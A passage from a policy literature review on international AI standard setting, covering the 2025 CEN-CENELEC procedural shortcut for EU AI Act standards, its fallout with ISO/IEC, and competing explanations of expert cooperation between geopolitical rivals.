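The most serious recent dispute began in Europe. The standards for the AI Act were due in August 2025, but in April CEN and CENELEC expected the work to run into 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported. At a meeting on 14–16 October, their technical boards took what they called exceptional and temporary measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the terms:

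- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.
- If the public enquiry on a draft had a positive result, the usual formal vote would be skipped. JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

The goal was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Leaders of several projects asked for the consensus process back, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*. The Commission supported the decision. Hennessy and Mügge say that if pressure from the Commission led to the decision, this was exceptional interference well beyond its remit, but they don't establish that it did.

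The effects soon spread beyond Europe. On 27 October, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* that the ISO and IEC committee on AI had decided not to develop two important standards for the AI Act in parallel with the Europeans. The United States and others opposed CEN's leadership. Peter Brown, a critic of the decision, described one grievance in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*: European national bodies vote in both the global and the European committee, while other countries' bodies have no vote on European standards that affect their companies.

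Brown saw three possible outcomes: reconciliation, two separate sets of standards, or limited cooperation under tighter Commission control. The third looks closest to what happened. In early 2026 the Europeans were still working with ISO and IEC on standards for system logging and natural language processing, and they expected the logging standard to support part of the AI Act.

ISO and IEC led those surviving projects, whereas the Americans reportedly objected to CEN's leadership. The dispute therefore looks like a coordination game over who writes the common standard. It also gives some support to the actors variable, because it followed a shortcut taken to meet a regulator's needs. But the best-documented split was between the United States and Europe, which are allies, rather than between the United States and China, so geopolitical rivalry seems to be a poor guide to where expert cooperation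 will break down.

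## How researchers have used the article, and other explanations

Bova and colleagues took up von Ingersleben-Seip's explanation and questioned the part about public goods. Fort's September 2024 policy brief uses the pattern the article describes rather than its explanation, citing it only for the point that ISO and IEC seem to be achieving "meaningful collaboration on technical AI standards". Fort thinks their independence from governments helps, which is close to the actors variable, but she doesn't discuss issues or games. The article is only part of her case for preferring ISO and IEC to the ITU, since she relies on Sheehan and Feldgoise for the ITU's faults.

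### Standards that rivals might write together

Fort's main subject is what AI safety institutes could contribute to standards. These are government-backed technical bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI. By August 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada each had one. She proposes three groupings and rates each on how quickly it could respond to new developments, how legitimate it would seem and how much technical expertise it would have:

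| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Most suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Process and management; measurement and testing |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interfaces and networking |

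Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, but China did not. Fort thinks the signatories have similar enough values and risk tolerance to agree on safety thresholds for the most capable models, which they could later submit to SC 42. She suggests that the United States and China work on plans for responding to AI incidents, which might also build trust. China had no formal safety institute, so a body such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology might take part instead. In the global model, the institutes would mostly advise their national standards bodies.

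This division of labor fits the issues variable fairly well. Fort assigns the standards that depend most on shared values to like-minded governments, and assigns the standards that let systems connect with each other to everyone.

Fort's low rating for SC 42's expertise is harder to reconcile with the article's account of technical experts cooperating. She describes SC 42's members as general standards organizations that mostly lack deep knowledge of AI and represent interested parties in their own countries, which could let industry capture the process. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a generalist organization can send a specialist to a working group. But if Fort is right, some of the cooperation may come from companies' shared interests rather than from the participants' expertise.

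Safety institutes also fall between the article's two kinds of actor, since they employ technical experts but belong to governments. If the American institute and a Chinese counterpart agreed on a standard for incident response, it would suggest that expertise matters more than independence from the state. Fort expected American suspicion of China to be the main barrier, and she hoped that preparations for the AI summit in Paris might provide the political backing. Hennessy and Mügge cite Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in February 2025, as evidence that the new administration opposed international regulation that would slow AI down.

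Other researchers have nonetheless taken up Fort's proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a treaty, repeats her advice that the institutes should help their national standards bodies and write standards themselves. The institutes might work faster than SC 42, but with less legitimacy.

The contrast between experts and governments also appears outside standard setting. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May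 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues explain that academics want a colleague's expertise and companies want compatible products so they can keep their access to foreign markets. Neither motive depends much on relations between governments, which supports the actors variable. The nuclear agreement is an exception, but the games variable can explain it because both governments would suffer from an accidental launch.

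But they also give a reason to expect trouble on technical issues. Testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon involves national security secrets, and some safety methods also make AI systems more capable. They recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Those locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. For AI, they think verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Even an entirely technical testing standard could therefore divide the rivals if writing it meant revealing too much.

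### How governments steer private bodies

Hennessy and Mügge study the same organizations from the government's side, asking how the EU keeps control over rules that it has left to private bodies to write. They compare CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and ISO/IEC, using more than fifty primary documents and ten off-the-record interviews from October 2024 to March 2025. The interviewees were four policymakers, two civil society representatives, two JTC 21 standard-setters, a journalist and an academic. Hennessy and Mügge do not test or reject von Ingersleben-Seip's explanation, and they do not cite her article, although she worked on RegulAite, the University of Amsterdam project that Mügge directs.

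Their theory distinguishes delegation from orchestration. In delegation, a public authority gives a body the power to make rules and can take that power back. In orchestration, the public authority enlists a body that already has its own authority, so it must rely on inducements. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are closer to delegation, because EU law gives them the job of writing European standards. ISO and IEC are closer to orchestration, because they would lose some credibility if the EU stopped recognizing them but could carry on working.

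Hennessy and Mügge treat these as two ends of a continuum and identify six kinds of inducement, including legal oversight, funding, persuasion and threats. ETSI has experienced several of them. After complaining about corporate influence there, the Commission gave ETSI a secondary role in its request for AI standards. ETSI then changed its rules so that only national standards bodies could help develop the standards that support EU law. Its funding from the Commission and the European Free Trade Association also fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody publicly explained the cut, so it may not have been a punishment.

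Hennessy and Mügge's findings support the idea that it matters who takes part and which issues are at stake. The Commission wanted to change who voted at ETSI because it expected different voters to make different decisions, and it became more involved in the work on AI because of fundamental rights. One Commission official told Hennessy and Mügge that knowledge wins arguments in standard setting and political pressure doesn't. This is consistent with experts behaving differently from diplomats, though a Commission official has an obvious reason to say it.

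The two explanations lead to different predictions when organizations have similar members and work on similar issues. JTC 21 and SC 42 are an example, and some people sit on both. Actors and issues alone give little reason to expect the two committees to behave differently. Hennessy and Mügge would expect a difference, because the EU has more power over JTC 21 than over SC 42. For example, EU law gives certain civil society groups a right to join CEN-CENELEC committees such as JTC 21, whereas some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests from the European Trade Union Confederation.

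The shortcut at JTC 21 in October 2025 also fits their theory better than it fits a simple comparison of members and issues, because CEN and CENELEC were working to the Commission's request. Von Ingersleben-Seip could perhaps treat the Commission's role as a change in the game, but then the games variable would explain the shortcut only by including a powerful player that has no vote on the committee.

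Hennessy and Mügge, however, set out to explain control rather than cooperation between rivals, and they studied only one public authority. Their work therefore can't show whether steering by the American or Chinese government makes the two countries' experts less willing to work together. They suggest that other researchers examine American and Chinese tactics.

### A larger role for the state

In *The geopolitics of technology standards*, Zúñiga, Burton and colleagues (2024) give a historical explanation of how the United States, the EU and China came to treat standards differently. They argue that all three are now moving toward a greater role for government.

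The American system grew out of distrust of government and a preference for private associations. In the 1970s some officials and legislators wanted more federal oversight, partly because large companies were using standards to shut out competitors. But a 1982 government circular left standard setting in private hands. Under the circular, federal agencies must still use private standards unless doing so is impractical or conflicts with the law. Concern about China has since changed the government's approach, and its 2023 standards strategy calls for more public investment and participation.

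Europe has combined public and private control since 1985, when lawmakers began setting essential requirements and leaving the technical details to European standards bodies. In 2022 the Commission sought more influence over those bodies.

China started with standards run entirely by the state. After it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, foreign standards and patent fees proved costly, and the government began to promote Chinese technology through its own standards. Its Wi-Fi and 3G standards largely failed abroad, but Chinese participants learned from them how international standard setting works. Zúñiga and colleagues see two parts to the current strategy. China takes part in the existing international bodies, and it promotes its own standards in partner countries, especially through its Belt and Road infrastructure program. A plan released in December 2021 commits China to aligning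 85 percent of its national standards with international ones.

Participation in the existing bodies fits von Ingersleben-Seip's pattern, but the alternative network could undermine that pattern. In the illustrative coordination game, a country gets 3 by following its rival's standard and 1 by going its own way. If enough partner countries adopted Chinese standards to raise China's payoff for going its own way above 3, China would no longer have a reason to follow its rival. Cooperation would then become harder, even if SC 42's members and agenda stayed the same.

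Zúñiga and colleagues expect standard setting to become more political. Von Ingersleben-Seip's abstract explains differences between types of organization, so it gives no particular reason to expect this trend unless the members, issues or games change. Junhua Zhu, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, similarly argues that ISO and IEC may decline in importance if nationalism erodes their experts' professionalism.

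Membership of SC 42 shows little sign of decline so far. Fort counted 39 participating members in August 2024, and Hennessy and Mügge counted 51 in November 2025. But governments may be encouraging their national bodies to join because standards have become more political, and a larger committee doesn't necessarily agree more often.

The signs of strain between Europe and the global bodies are clearer. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, from January 2026, attributes reduced collaboration between CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC partly to the geopolitical climate, which supports the prediction that standard setting would become more political. But Zúñiga and colleagues also presumed that the EU would align its interests with those of the United States, and the American objections to CEN's leadership in October 2025 are evidence against that. Their history seems to explain why governments care about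 standards better than it predicts which governments will come into conflict.

### Firms that do not need a common standard

Von Ingersleben-Seip's later work puts more emphasis on companies. *A Tale of Two Metaverses* (2025) examines the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds. She compared policies from the United States, the EU and China and studied which companies lead in four layers of the technology: content, platforms, infrastructure and hardware, and supporting services such as payments. For China, she relied largely on translations and secondary sources.

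She found that American technology giants dominate a consumer-focused metaverse in Western markets, while Chinese giants dominate a separate, industrial one in China. The EU wants an open metaverse in which different virtual worlds work together, but it has no comparable companies to build one. She writes that the EU is mainly driving the efforts to write technical standards, which are still "in their infancy". However, her main source for their lack of progress dates from 2022, and she also notes that Chinese companies and experts participate in the Metaverse Standards Forum, an industry group. Her evidence for separate systems is therefore stronger than her evidence that standards work was stagnant in 2025.

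Von Ingersleben-Seip doesn't cite her 2023 article here, but the metaverse is a difficult case for it. Making virtual worlds compatible is largely a technical issue, and an industry forum already brings experts together. One would expect fairly easy cooperation based on her actors and issues variables.

The firms' incentives may explain why progress has been slow. Censorship and regulation largely confine Chinese platforms to their home market, while Western bans and sanctions hold back Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Companies that can't sell much in each other's markets gain little from a standard that connects them. Within each market, a dominant company may also prefer a closed system because its users can't easily leave.

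Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dominant company earns 5 from a closed system and 4 from an open one, while a smaller rival earns 1 and 3. Opening the system raises their combined earnings from 6 to 7, but the dominant company loses 1, so it has no reason to agree. This isn't a coordination game, even though the issue is technical and both parties are firms. Unlike in the conflict of values, the smaller company could pay the larger one to open its system and still be better off. A regulator could also require the system to be open.

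AI standards may face the same problem. Canayaz and Wang found that AI standards raise the value of firms as the standards mature, so companies in general have a reason to support them. But a company that already controls the chips, cloud services or models that others depend on may gain more from keeping its system closed. Von Ingersleben-Seip still hopes that transnational standard-setting organizations can produce shared metaverse standards, which she thinks could benefit digital rights and competition. The dominant companies would need a reason to adopt them. Laws such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, which she describes as an attempt to curb the power of large platforms, might provide one.
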